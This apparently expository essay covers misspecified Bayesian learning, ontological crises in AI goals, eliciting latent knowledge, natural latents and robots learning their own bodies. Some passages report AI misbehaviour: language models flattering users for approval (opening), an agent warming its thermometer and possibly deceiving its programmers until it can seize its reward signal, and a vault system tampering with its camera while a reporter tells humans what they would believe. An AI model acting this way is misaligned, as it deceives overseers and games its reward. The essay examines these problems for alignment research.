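Economists call shop B's position a Berk–Nash equilibrium. *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I* (2026) explains that the action is the best one given the belief, and the belief is the best fit to the data that the action produces. Xu, Qu and colleagues apply the idea to language models in *Epistemic Traps* (2026). They argue that a model that cannot represent the difference between a user's approval and a correct answer may flatter users, receive approval, and so confirm that flattery works. Changing the size of the reward might then not help. They report that six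 model families behaved as this theory predicts. This result is suggestive, but a language model could behave this way without containing anything like a list of hypotheses.

### Noticing that nothing fits

Bayes' rule only reweights the hypotheses the learner starts with, so a hypothesis with zero prior probability stays at zero. It also rescales the probabilities to add up to 1, which hides any failure that all the hypotheses share. If they all predict badly, the least bad one still ends up with a probability near 1. Adding "none of the above" as a hypothesis does not solve this, because Bayes' rule requires each hypothesis to assign a probability to the data, and "none of the above" gives no probability for, say, a coin landing heads.

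Apart from updating by Bayes' rule, a learner can run what statisticians call a predictive check, which tests whether its most probable hypothesis could plausibly have produced the data. The learner that settled on 0.5 sees about 70 heads in 100 flips, but a fair coin gives that many or more in only about one of every 25,000 sets of 100 flips.

Another check compares the learner's surprise with the surprise it expected. The surprise of an observation is minus the logarithm of its probability, and the average surprise expected under a hypothesis is the hypothesis's entropy. With the fair coin, a learner sure of 2/3 expects an average of 0.64 nats per flip but gets about 0.75, and the gap is clear after a few hundred flips. This check doesn't help the learner that settled on 0.5, because it assigns heads and tails the same surprise, 0.69 nats. Even a thousand heads in a row would be exactly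 as surprising as it expected.

Counting heads also fails to detect a coin that strictly alternates, because exactly half of its flips are heads. To catch this pattern, the learner has to check how often a flip matches the one before it. A check can reveal a missing hypothesis only if the learner thinks to compute a feature of the data that exposes it.

The false certainty is easier to reduce. Huggins and Miller recommend drawing many random resamples of the data, computing the hypotheses' probabilities on each, and averaging the results. If the resamples are suitably small, two equally wrong hypotheses each get a probability of about one half. *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* (2025) shows that a learner which gives each new update very little weight can beat a strict Bayesian. It learns slowly, but it approaches the best mixture of its hypotheses. For the fair coin, an equal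 mixture of 1/3 and 2/3 is exactly right.

### Sets of distributions

Infra-Bayesianism is a framework that grew out of the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy's research programme. An ordinary hypothesis gives a probability to every observation, but an infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions, without assigning probabilities to which one is right. For example, a hypothesis can specify that the first coin lands heads half the time and leave the second coin's behaviour completely open. The agent picks the action whose worst case over the set is best.

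*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* illustrates the benefit of infra-Bayesianism with a bet. There are two yes-no questions, each equally likely to have either answer. Omega picks one and offers a bet on it that pays $1.10 for a right answer and costs $1 for a wrong one. Bob, an ordinary Bayesian, assumes that his answer has no effect on the truth, so he values the bet at 5 cents. But Omega can predict both the truth and Bob's answers, and asks a question Bob will get wrong whenever there is one. Bob wins only when he would be right about both questions, which happens a quarter of the time, so he loses 47.5 cents a round on average. Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, includes every way Omega might choose in her hypotheses. She would lose money in the worst case, so she declines.

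The same caution can cost Ingrid money. If her hypothesis about the second coin were "somewhere between 0.5 and 0.9, and possibly different each time", she would value the 60p ticket at 50p and turn down a good bet forever. The truth must also fit at least one of her sets, a much weaker requirement than realizability but one that can still fail to hold.

Computing the worst case is also hard. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) studies agents that choose repeatedly among options, where each hypothesis is a set of linear constraints on the average outcome. It presents an algorithm that runs in reasonable time. The algorithm's total shortfall, measured against the best worst-case result available to someone who knew the right constraints, grows roughly as √T after T rounds, so the shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. Several small extensions of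 the problem are NP-hard, which makes a fast general algorithm unlikely.

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built the first working agent of this type. It outperformed standard learning agents in the worst case, but only on simple problems with a few possible outcomes and no state that carries over from one choice to the next.

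### Several models, and new ones

An agent can also keep several models at different levels of detail. The household robot might plan its day with one temperature per room and switch to a model of air currents when the bedroom forecast fails. MIRI notes that standard probability theory gives little guidance on when to switch, or on how to translate between models whose parts do not correspond. If the two models give different forecasts for tomorrow morning, the difference may be harmless rounding or a sign that one model needs revision. A commenter on *Embedded World-Models* adds that useful models need not be ordered by level of detail. For example, one may group people by family and another by employer.

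A learner with several models may still lack a true one, and Demski and Garrabrant conclude that a realistic agent must be able to think of new possibilities. But it is hard to decide how much to trust a hypothesis that someone proposes after seeing the data. After 100 flips, somebody could propose that the coin was bound to produce exactly those 100 outcomes and will now land heads forever. This hypothesis gives the past data a probability of 1, compared with about one in 10³⁰ for a fair coin, so the learner will strongly favour it unless its prior probability is tiny. The next tail refutes it, but someone can easily propose another that fits all the flips so far equally well. The learner can guard against this by scoring each new hypothesis only on later data, which throws away evidence, or by penalising complicated hypotheses, as AIXI does.

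*On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* finds that learners that accept new hypotheses along the way can lose the guarantee of reaching the truth. They may also act against their own plans. For example, an agent that sold tickets on Monday, when 0.5 was its best hypothesis, may buy them back on Tuesday after it thinks of 0.7.

Adding 0.7 to the list doesn't change the agent's ontology, because the agent could already represent a coin with a fixed chance of heads. To represent a coin that alternates, the agent needs a relation between one flip and the next, which no fixed chance can express. It can add this relation without a new sensor, because the flips were already in its data. One system for the ARC-AGI-3 games adds missing distinctions of this sort while it plays.

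## The longer corridor: carrying a goal into a new ontology

An agent that adds 0.7 to its list of coin biases can keep its goal unchanged, but if it replaces its whole ontology, its goal may no longer refer to anything. De Blanc gives the example of an agent that must keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its programmers wrote its model in classical physics, so they could define temperature by the movement of atoms. Later the agent switches to a quantum model, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. The agent now predicts its surroundings better, but it cannot evaluate any outcome because its goal is still defined by the movement of atoms.

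An agent faces an ontological crisis when it has replaced the ontology in which its goal was defined. The problem arises because programmers who write a goal by hand need an ontology they understand, but an agent that could never improve on that ontology would not be very powerful.

Programmers can avoid the crisis by defining the goal on percepts, as in AIXI. De Blanc rejects this approach because builders care about what happens in the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy that the agent may try to manipulate. An agent rewarded for a thermometer reading of 20 °C could warm the thermometer in its hand. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) add that punishing such tricks may only teach a capable agent to deceive its programmers until it can safely take control of the reward signal.

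### A map between two models

De Blanc proposes translating the goal instead. He works with finite state models, which are partially observable Markov decision processes with a finite number of hidden states. He calls the agent's actions motor symbols and its observations sensor symbols.

Each motor symbol x has a transition matrix, Tˣ, with one column per starting state. The column lists the probabilities of the states that may come next. This is the matrix for "move left" in a corridor of four places, where an agent already at the left end stays there:

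| | From 1 | From 2 | From 3 | From 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| To 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| To 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| To 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An output matrix, A, gives the probability of each sensor symbol in each state. The sets of sensor and motor symbols stay the same in every model. De Blanc lists replacing sensors or motors as an open problem, so his method would not cover a device that grows a new sensor.

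Call the old model O₀ and the new one O₁. The translation is a matrix φ with one column for each new state, giving the probabilities of the old states it might correspond to. If U₀ is the old goal, which assigns a value to each old state, the new goal is

U₁(new state j) = Σᵢ U₀(old state i) × φᵢⱼ

De Blanc wants φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the names of their states. If the models are identical apart from names, φ should match them exactly, and if they are nearly identical, the match should be nearly exact.

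To find such a φ, he also looks for a matrix in the other direction, which he writes φ⁻¹ although it may not be a true inverse. The test is bisimulation, which means that each model can stand in for the other. Take a state of the new model, translate it into old terms, let the old model predict the result of an action, and translate the prediction back. The result should match what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold with the models swapped, and translated states should give the right sensor readings. De Blanc measures each mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D, added up over the columns of the matrices, and looks for the φ and φ⁻¹ that minimise

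Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

(The printed formula has an extra matrix in each sensor term, so the sizes do not fit. This version follows his description in words.)

He imagines that, in practice, programmers would state the goal in one ontology and, before anyone switched the agent on, a computer would translate it into every other ontology the agent might adopt.

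### Five places instead of four

De Blanc's test case is an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four places. It can move left or right and see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five places.

He used hill-climbing, which starts from random matrices and keeps making small changes that lower the sum. The best of ten runs produced this φ:

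| | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The new middle place counts as about half old place 2 and half old place 3. Each row also shows how the goal of standing in one of the old places translates to the new corridor. The bottom row assigns 1 to the new right end and 0 to everywhere else, so the agent's goal carries over.

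The translation is rougher in the middle. Suppose the agent is in the new middle place and moves left. In old terms it starts in place 2 or 3, so it ends up in place 1 or 2. Translating this back with the φ⁻¹ from the same run gives a 51% probability that it is at the left end and only a 35% probability that it is next to the left end. In the five-place corridor it would certainly be next to the left end. Mismatches of this kind make up nearly all of the total, about 6.9 nats for the printed matrices. Translating the new middle place into the old ontology and back recovers it only 28% of the time, although de Blanc observes that this round trip nearly recovers a state.

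The right end was also an easy goal to carry over, because it has its own sensor reading. If φ gave the new right end no share of old place 4, the old model would give the reading "right end" zero probability there, and the divergence would be infinite. The goal "stand in place 3" has no sensor reading of its own. Its row gives the highest value to new place 4, so an agent that used to stand third from the left would now stand fourth from the left. Its distance from the right end stays the same, but nothing in either model shows which distance the programmers cared about.

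### Where the method runs out

Hill-climbing can stop at a local optimum, where every small change makes the sum worse although a better solution exists elsewhere. De Blanc's runs found several. Even the best result is slightly lopsided. Its φ⁻¹ gives old place 2 a 1.4% share of the left end but old place 3 no share of the right end. The corridor is symmetric, so either a better solution exists or this one's mirror image fits equally well.

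De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it is computationally intractable for large ontologies. For the corridor, φ has 20 entries. A model that describes a house using twenty yes-or-no facts has about a million states, and a map between two such models has about a trillion entries.

More computing power would not help when several maps fit equally well. Suppose a robot stands in a hall next to a light switch and cannot see any lamp. In its old model the house has one lamp, and pressing the switch turns it on if it was off and off if it was on. The robot's goal is that the lamp should be on. In its new model the house has two lamps, one in the cellar and one in the attic, and the switch flips both. The robot can press the switch or wait, and its sensor gives the same reading in every state. "The lamp" could now be either one:

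| Cellar lamp | Attic lamp | Value if "the lamp" is the cellar lamp | Value if "the lamp" is the attic lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | 1 | 1 |
| On | Off | 1 | 0 |
| Off | On | 0 | 1 |
| Off | Off | 0 | 0 |

Both maps give a sum of 8 ln 2, about 5.5 nats. No map can do better, because two old states cannot identify one of four new ones. But if the robot learns that the cellar lamp is on and the attic lamp is off, it should wait under one map and press the switch under the other. Two more maps, which swap "on" with "off", fit just as well because the names of states don't matter. A light sensor in the attic would break the tie in favour of the attic lamp, even if the owner had always meant the one in the cellar. What the owner meant is a fact about the owner that neither model contains. De Blanc suggests studying how people reinterpret their values when their own ontologies change.

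In a forum thread on the paper, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, one commenter said it was premature to look for specific algorithms because choosing an ontology involves so many hard philosophical problems. The lamps support that view. Another asked why de Blanc used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which gives a different result when the two distributions are swapped. There is a practical reason to use his order. Each action in the corridor has only one possible outcome, so with the order reversed, the sum would be infinite unless the translated predictions were exactly right. No map between four places and five achieves that, so all maps would tie at infinity.

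### An agent that never leaves its ontology

A more basic objection, also from forum discussion, is that some agents would never have an ontological crisis. Suppose an agent's goal is defined in the same terms as its prior over possible worlds. Bayes' rule can't take the agent outside those worlds. If none of them fits the evidence, the agent becomes increasingly confused. If the prior is rich enough, the agent builds a model of the new facts from the old terms. Either way, the goal still applies unchanged, though it may no longer match reality as its designers intended.

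Both outcomes can happen in the corridor. Suppose the agent walks from end to end, but considers only hypotheses in which the corridor has four places and each move fails with some fixed probability. Every crossing takes four moves when three should be enough, so the agent settles on the closest hypothesis it has and wrongly concludes that a quarter of its moves fail.

With a richer prior, the agent could consider that one of the places is sticky, meaning it always takes an extra move to cross. Either a sticky place 2 or a sticky place 3 would explain every observation perfectly. If place 3 is sticky, it covers the middle of the five real places and the one to its right. If place 2 is sticky, place 3 covers only the one to the right of the middle. An agent that gives the two explanations equal probability will value the middle place at one half for the goal "stand in place 3", and the place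 to its right at 1. These are almost exactly the numbers in de Blanc's table, and this agent gets them by ordinary Bayesian averaging, without a map.

So the objection is right that an agent can do without a separate translation step, at least if its prior is rich enough. But the ambiguity remains as uncertainty between two hypotheses that no observation can separate, so the choice between them depends on the agent's prior. The objection also depends on designers writing the prior and the goal in the same terms, which is hard to do for an agent that learns its model from data.

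### Finding diamonds in a world model

When an agent learns its own model, someone has to find the things in that model that the goal refers to. Soares and Fallenstein call this the ontology identification problem. Their example is a system whose score depends on how much diamond its environment contains. The goal is about atoms, but the world model is a computer program with a record of its inputs and outputs, so someone has to specify which parts of the program's activity correspond to atoms. MIRI's *New report* (2015) announces a longer paper by Soares on agents that must work out what kind of universe contains and computes them, and then achieve complex goals in it.

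Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* uses diamond as its example because diamond has a crisp definition, carbon atoms covalently bound to four other carbon atoms. But the programmers may not know what the universe is ultimately made of, and if they do, they may still not know how the agent's model represents it. *Ontology identification* uses AIXItl to illustrate this difficulty. The programs that have best predicted AIXItl's percepts presumably represent the environment somehow, but there is no general rule for translating a program's internal workings into a statement about carbon.

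De Blanc's method needs both models written as tables of states. Here only the goal's ontology is readable, and the other model is a program or network that predicts well.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, study this problem for trained networks. They imagine a vault that protects a diamond with sensors and actuators too complicated for a person to operate. A network called the predictor takes in camera footage and a possible series of actions, and predicts the video that the camera would record next. People judge which predicted videos look good, and the system carries out a plan that leads to one. The system could therefore choose a plan that replaces the diamond with a fake or tampers with the camera, because the predicted video would still look good.

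To predict that video correctly, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering. So the proposal is to train a second network, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal activity and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People can supply correct answers only for situations they understand, and the hope is that the reporter will also answer honestly in situations they don't.

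Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would do equally well in training. The direct translator converts the predictor's model into human terms. For example, if the predictor represents what is at each position in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and reports whether it is inside the vault. The human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video and reports that. The two do equally well because they give the same answers whenever people judge the situation correctly, as people do throughout the training data. If the data included human mistakes, the human simulator would do better in training because it would copy them.

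A small version of the vault shows that de Blanc's method would pick the human simulator's answer. In the old ontology, the diamond is either present or absent, and the camera always shows which. The new ontology adds a third state, in which the diamond is gone and a picture of it hangs in front of the camera. If φ translated this state as "absent", the old model would assign zero probability to the diamond image the camera actually shows, making the divergence infinite. When waiting is the only action, the best φ translates the state as "present" with certainty, so the agent values the picture as much as the diamond. De Blanc wanted goals to be about the world, but his criterion turns this one into a goal about percepts.

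Christiano and colleagues looked for ways to penalise the human simulator during training, and found a counterexample to each. A penalty on complexity favours the direct translator only if translating from the predictor's ontology is simpler than modelling a person. If the predictor represents the world as fields and atoms, the translation to "diamond" may be more complicated. They found a penalty on computing time more promising, because the translator can reuse inferences the predictor has already made, but it has a similar weakness.

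Another idea is to make the reporter answer from an early stage of the predictor's computation, before the predictor has worked out the final video. This fails if a robber first tampers with the camera so that nobody will ever notice a theft, and only then decides whether to steal the diamond. After the tampering, the reporter can already predict what people will believe, but not whether the diamond will be stolen, so pressure to answer early will make it report the belief.

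They thought a change of fundamental physics, like the one in de Blanc's opening example, was a useful picture but not very likely. They worried most about messy mismatches, where some of a network's computation has no short explanation in human terms. In December 2021 they hoped for significant progress within a year.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) later made some parts of the problem more precise by treating an ontology as a function that assigns a list of feature values to each possible course of events. A linear ontology translation is a linear function that converts one ontology's list into the other's for every course of events. If an AI tracks the temperature in each corner of a room and a person thinks only of the room's average temperature, the translation adds the four numbers and divides by four. This defines a correct translation, but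 finding one for a trained network is a separate problem.

Two other proposals change the task. *Research Agenda* suggests a process that outputs a symbolic world model, which people could read from the start. *Constituting What Counts*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that people and AI systems each build their own picture of the world, and that designers should build a meeting point rather than look for the one right ontology. A meeting point might help with the lamps, because the owner could tell the robot which lamp matters. It would help less with the vault unless it also gave people access to what the predictor represents about the camera.

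### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when a translation must exist. They consider two Bayesian agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each explains the observations with latent variables, quantities the agent infers but does not observe. Alice's latent might be a gas's temperature, while Bob's might be something she has never heard of.

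Wentworth and Lorell assume that each agent's latent satisfies mediation, which means that once an agent knows the latent's value, X₁ gives no further information about X₂. Alice's latent is natural if it also satisfies redundancy, which means that either X₁ or X₂ alone is enough to determine it.

They prove that if Alice's latent is natural, it must be a function of Bob's latent, whatever Bob's is. This is because X₁ and X₂ each determine Alice's latent, so it is something they share. Bob's latent accounts for everything X₁ and X₂ share, so it must determine Alice's latent.

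No weaker condition would give Alice this guarantee. Bob might use X₁ as his latent, since X₁ trivially accounts for whatever it shares with X₂. The translation would then work only if X₁ determines Alice's latent. Bob might instead use X₂, so X₂ must also determine Alice's latent.

The theorem also holds approximately. In one example, Carol has a biased coin but no idea what its bias is. She flips it 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same again. The two batches nearly always agree, and knowing either one leaves at most about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's result, compared with 1 bit for someone who knows nothing. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that result.

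Temperature is their standard physical example. Any sizeable chunk of a gas at equilibrium gives nearly the same estimate of the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the detailed state of one chunk gives almost no information about a chunk some distance away. Temperature is therefore approximately a natural latent, and the theorem seems to solve the problem for de Blanc's first agent. If the agent's quantum model explains what the chunks have in common, the temperature must be recoverable from that model, even if the model contains no atoms.

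The theorem requires the two models to make the same predictions about the chunks, but an agent usually changes its physics because the old and new theories disagree about some observation. The theorem can still apply to other observations, such as thermometer readings in two corners of a warm room, where the classical and quantum predictions are practically the same. However, a commenter on the online version of *Natural Latents* notes that there is no proof that near-agreement on predictions is enough, whereas the other conditions are proven to need only hold approximately, though there may be partial ways around this.

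Another comment there points out that people often care about things that typical sensors do not determine. No reading determines whether either lamp in the robot's house is on, so neither lamp is a natural latent. In the vault, any two frames of the video determine whether the camera shows a diamond, but not whether the diamond is there, so the guarantee covers only the picture. De Blanc rejected percepts because of goals about things that sensors do not determine.

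Even where the guarantee holds, it establishes only that a translation exists, and someone still has to find it inside the new model. In *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), Wentworth writes that natural latents indicate which variables should appear in high-level laws, but reveal little about the laws themselves or how a neural network represents those variables. He now focuses mainly on these gaps.

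Some readers doubt that the approach will get much further. One commenter on *The Plan − 2025 Update* objects that concepts such as love and humour may depend on how human minds are built, so an AI with a different kind of mind might not arrive at them. Another thinks natural latents give a better understanding of some "extremely toy cases" but expects a theory of concepts to need a great many separate ideas. Temperature suits the approach about as well as any concept could, because every part of a gas carries the same information about it, whereas no two observations of a person would each be enough to determine whether that person is in love.

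## Robots that work out what their own sensors and motors do

De Blanc's agent already had a model that connected its sensor and motor signals to places in a corridor. Engineers normally supply that connection for a robot. They know, for example, that channel 7 is a distance sensor pointing left, and they write the software accordingly. AIXI could work without this help because some program on its list describes the wiring correctly, but no computer can search that list, so a real learner needs shortcuts.

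Pierce and Kuipers (1997), in *Map Learning with Uninterpreted Sensors and Effectors*, looked for such shortcuts. Their agent was a program that had to learn to use a simulated robot in a 6 by 4 metre room. At each step the agent received 29 numbers and sent back two. It had no information about what any of them meant, except that nothing changes when both outputs are zero.

The first 24 numbers were distances to the nearest object in 24 directions, up to one metre. One of the distance sensors was broken and always read 0.2. The 25th number was the battery voltage, and the last four came from a compass. The two outputs drove a pair of treads, like a tank's.

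### Twenty-nine numbers without labels

The agent began by wandering. It sent a random pair of outputs for one second, taking ten sets of readings as it did so, and then picked another pair. After five minutes it had 3,000 sets of readings, which it used to compare every sensor with every other.

One comparison was the average gap between two sensors' readings at the same moment. Here is an invented example:

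| Sensor | Moment 1 | Moment 2 | Moment 3 | Average gap from A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 | – |
| B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.07 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.50 |

Sensors A and B probably point in nearly the same direction. The average gap between readings differs from correlation, since two sensors that rise and fall together, with one always reading 0.5 higher, are perfectly correlated but have an average gap of 0.5. The other comparison was how often each sensor takes each value, and here a touch sensor that reads only 0 or 1 differs sharply from a distance sensor.

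The agent treated two sensors as similar if, on both measures, the distance between them was less than twice the distance from each to its own closest match. The front sensor was similar to the two on either side of it. The agent then linked these small groups into chains, so all 23 working distance sensors formed one group, even though those on opposite sides of the robot had little in common in their readings. The broken sensor, the battery and the four compass elements each stayed alone, so the agent had not recognised the compass as a single instrument.

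To recover the layout, the agent looked for an arrangement of 23 points in which the distance between any two matched the average gap between those two sensors. An exact match may need as many as 22 dimensions. The agent ranked the dimensions by how much of the variation each one explained and kept the first two, because the contribution fell most steeply after the second. It then adjusted the points to reduce the remaining errors. The resulting layout was a ring, with a space where the broken sensor sat. A ring and its mirror image have the same distances between points, so the agent could not determine which direction was clockwise, though it did not need this information.

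### From motor signals to a map

Once the agent had a layout of its sensors, it could detect movement. When the robot turns, the low reading from a nearby wall passes from one sensor to the next around the ring. The agent tried many pairs of motor signals, each in many places, and averaged the movement each pair produced at each point of the ring. It then applied principal component analysis to these averages to find a few basic patterns that can be added together to reproduce all the others.

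The strongest pattern was a pure rotation and the second was a forward movement. The third was nearly as strong as the second (0.27 against 0.35), so the agent could not tell from strength alone how many patterns to keep. It kept a pattern only if some pair of motor signals closely reproduced it. Rotation matched the pair (−0.66, 0.74), which runs the treads in opposite directions, and forward movement matched (0.74, 0.68). The agent had now worked out two controls, "turn" and "advance". It found the same two on a robot whose motors turned and advanced it directly. The method also worked on a simulated camera sliding over a photograph of the Oregon coast, where it recovered a 5 by 5 grid of light sensors and three kinds of movement.

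Next, the agent looked for a quantity it could use to steer. It built candidates from the readings, such as the largest reading or the lowest reading in one part of the ring (a local minimum), and tested whether it could predict how each would change when it turned or advanced. The local minimum passed this test. A person would recognize it as the distance to a nearby wall. Advancing lowers it when the robot faces the wall, raises it when the robot faces away, and leaves it constant when the robot moves parallel to the wall. The agent could therefore drive to a set distance from a wall and follow the wall at that distance.

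Wall-following lets the robot turn a continuous room into a map. The robot follows a wall until another path becomes available, for instance at a corner, and can then choose between paths. It reduces its readings to a finite set of views and its behaviours to a finite set of actions, and represents the room as a network of views connected by actions. Pierce and Kuipers' methods stop at this stage. Kuipers had already worked with Yung-Tai Byun on the remaining steps, which distinguish places that look alike and add distances and directions.

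The distance to a wall is defined from the old readings, like "cold room" for the household robot, so it adds no new kind of thing. A place does, because two different corners can give identical readings, and no definition in terms of the current readings can then tell them apart. An agent that maps places has changed its ontology without any change to its sensors or motors.

### Counting the dimensions of space

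Philipona, O'Regan and Nadal asked in *Is there something out there?* (2003) whether an agent could discover that space exists. They simulated an organism with arbitrarily connected inputs and outputs, and showed that it could deduce the number of dimensions of the space it lived in. In *Perception of the structure of the physical world using unknown multimodal sensors*, Philipona, O'Regan and colleagues asked the same question about an algorithm attached to an unknown body.

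The argument starts from the mathematician Henri Poincaré's observation that an agent can undo the effect of a change in an object's position by moving. If a lamp shifts a centimetre to the right, the agent can get its old sensor readings back by shifting a centimetre to the right too, but no movement will restore them if the lamp changes colour.

Imagine a robot eye on a rail, facing a lamp on a parallel rail, with nothing else in view. The eye can slide and can widen its pupil. The lamp can slide and can change colour. The robot counts the independent ways in which its light readings change under small movements:

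| What changes | Independent ways the readings change |
|---|---|
| Only the eye | 2 (sliding, pupil) |
| Only the lamp | 2 (sliding, colour) |
| Both | 3 (sliding, pupil, colour) |

The last count is 3 rather than 4 because sliding the eye and sliding the lamp have the same kind of effect. The overlap is 2 + 2 − 3 = 1, which matches the rail's one dimension.

Objects that are not confined to a rail can turn as well as shift. A rigid object on a table can shift in two directions and turn about one axis, so it can move in three independent ways. In ordinary space it can shift in three directions and turn about three axes, which makes six. In n dimensions the number is n(n + 1)/2, so an agent that finds an overlap of six can conclude that its space has three dimensions, without knowing which of its inputs come from eyes.

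The overlap counts any change the agent can undo, whether or not it is spatial. If the lamp grows brighter instead of changing colour, the agent can cancel the effect by narrowing its pupil. The third count then falls to 2, the overlap rises to 2, and brightness looks like a second dimension of space. An agent that cannot move in some direction will miss that direction. For the method to work, the world must also change at times while the agent keeps still. Only the robot moved in Pierce and Kuipers' room, so the overlap would have been zero.

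The number of dimensions is also only a small part of a space's geometry. *Discovering space* (2018) tries to derive more of that geometry from a naive agent's experience, including which positions are neighbours and how distances behave. It criticises several earlier approaches for inferring properties of the environment without defining what makes an experience spatial. In *Space as an Invention of Active Agents* (2016), Terekhov and O'Regan found few studies of spatial concepts that do not depend on a particular kind of sensor, and counted the 2003 work among the exceptions. Robots that learn models of their own bodies were already much more common.

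### Robots that model their own bodies

The best-known early example is a four-legged robot that Bongard, Zykov and Lipson described in *Resilient Machines Through Continuous Self-Modeling* (2006). The robot started with a description of its parts but not of how they fitted together. It moved its motors, recorded how its body tilted, and generated candidate models of its body that tilted the same way in simulation.

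The robot chose its next movement by looking for one that its candidate models predicted would have different results. Suppose one model has a leg at the front and another has it at the back. If both predict a tilt of 5° for some movement, trying it does not help the robot choose between them. If one predicts a tilt of 10° forwards for another movement and the other predicts 10° backwards, a single trial eliminates one of them. After about fifteen rounds, the robot used its best model to work out how to walk. When the researchers removed part of a leg, the robot revised its model and found a different gait.

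That robot's hypotheses were all assemblies of rigid parts in a physics simulator, so they would not suit a soft rubber hand. Later robots learned their shape from cameras. In 2022, Boyuan Chen and colleagues had a robot arm learn which points in space its body would occupy for any setting of its joints, accurate to about 1% of the workspace.

Li, Zhang and colleagues went further in *Controlling diverse robots by inferring Jacobian fields with deep networks*, which appeared in *Nature* in 2025. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. Here the inputs are motor commands and the output is the movement of one point on the robot. Here are invented figures for a finger with two motors:

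| Point | One unit of motor 1 moves it | One unit of motor 2 moves it |
|---|---|---|
| Fingertip | 3 mm right | 2 mm up |
| Knuckle | 1 mm right | Not at all |

To move the fingertip 6 mm right and 4 mm up, the controller sends two units to each motor, which also moves the knuckle 2 mm right. A Jacobian field contains a table for every point of the robot, showing how each motor moves that point. The tables change as the robot bends, so the controller makes a small movement, observes the robot again and recalculates.

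The network learned the field from two to three hours of video of each robot carrying out random commands, filmed by twelve cameras. After training, it needed only one camera. It worked on a rigid robot hand, a soft hand driven by air pressure, a flexible wrist and a cheap toy-like arm, without a description of their materials or joints. Pierce and Kuipers' earlier averaged motion patterns resemble this field, but they cover 23 points on a ring of sensors rather than every visible point on the robot.

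### Language models that already know what a hand is

A language model may never have moved anything, but it has been trained on a great deal of text about joints, cameras and dishwashers, and someone can describe to it in words what a robot's controls do.

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested this in November with a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The ten tasks included playing a melody on a toy piano and carrying a box to a shelf. For each task, a model had five practice episodes, from which it could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and task details.

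OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with 43. Astra succeeded every time at playing the piano, using an abacus and fitting a part onto a moving cart. In the navigation task, every model walked the robot to its goal every time. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models got only five dishes into the rack, and no episode ended with any laundry in the washing machine.

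Each model had the help of a harness, the software around a language model that determines what it is shown, what it remembers and which actions it may take. This harness let the model write and run programs to control the robot, gave it the goal in words, and carried the model's files over from practice to the test.

How much a harness supplies can matter more than the choice of model. In 2026, before that autumn's models came out, Anthropic found that language models mostly failed when they drove a robot's joints directly but could complete real tasks when they supervised a pretrained controller. The harness in *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) supplied even more, giving a physical G1 robot ready-made skills for walking to a place, picking things up and opening drawers, and a memory of where it had seen things. With GPT Astra choosing among the skills, the robot tidied a kitchen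 it had never seen.

The Chinese outlet 华尔街见闻's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* (2026) reports tests on RoboColiseum, a simulated robot benchmark, that removed parts of a harness to show what each contributes. Without feedback on how far each movement had missed its target, success at following instructions fell from 90% to 80%, and the average time rose from about 33 minutes to 58. The system put blocks into a box in all four layouts tested when it had a record of its earlier actions, but in only two when it didn't. In the other two, it picked up the block and then kept repeating the same failed placement. Without a description of the gripper's shape, a model had trouble working out how to position the hand.

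In the same tests, a model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly, then lifted it properly after a hint about the handles. Its ontology included the word "pot", but it failed to use the connection between the pot and this particular pair of hands. The Jacobian network learns that sort of connection, while the language model has to get it from a description or from practice.

Even so, language models are doing well against specialised robot software. They hold the top two places in the index that Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) describes, although a dedicated system still beat the four models on RoboColiseum's harder manipulation tasks. Starting with prior knowledge seems to work better than starting with none, at least on robots that resemble the ones people write about. But if somebody shuffled the labels on the joints, a language model would start with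 wrong information and need practice to correct it. Shuffling the 29 sensors wouldn't affect Pierce and Kuipers' older agent, because it never used their names or order.

### What the builders had already decided

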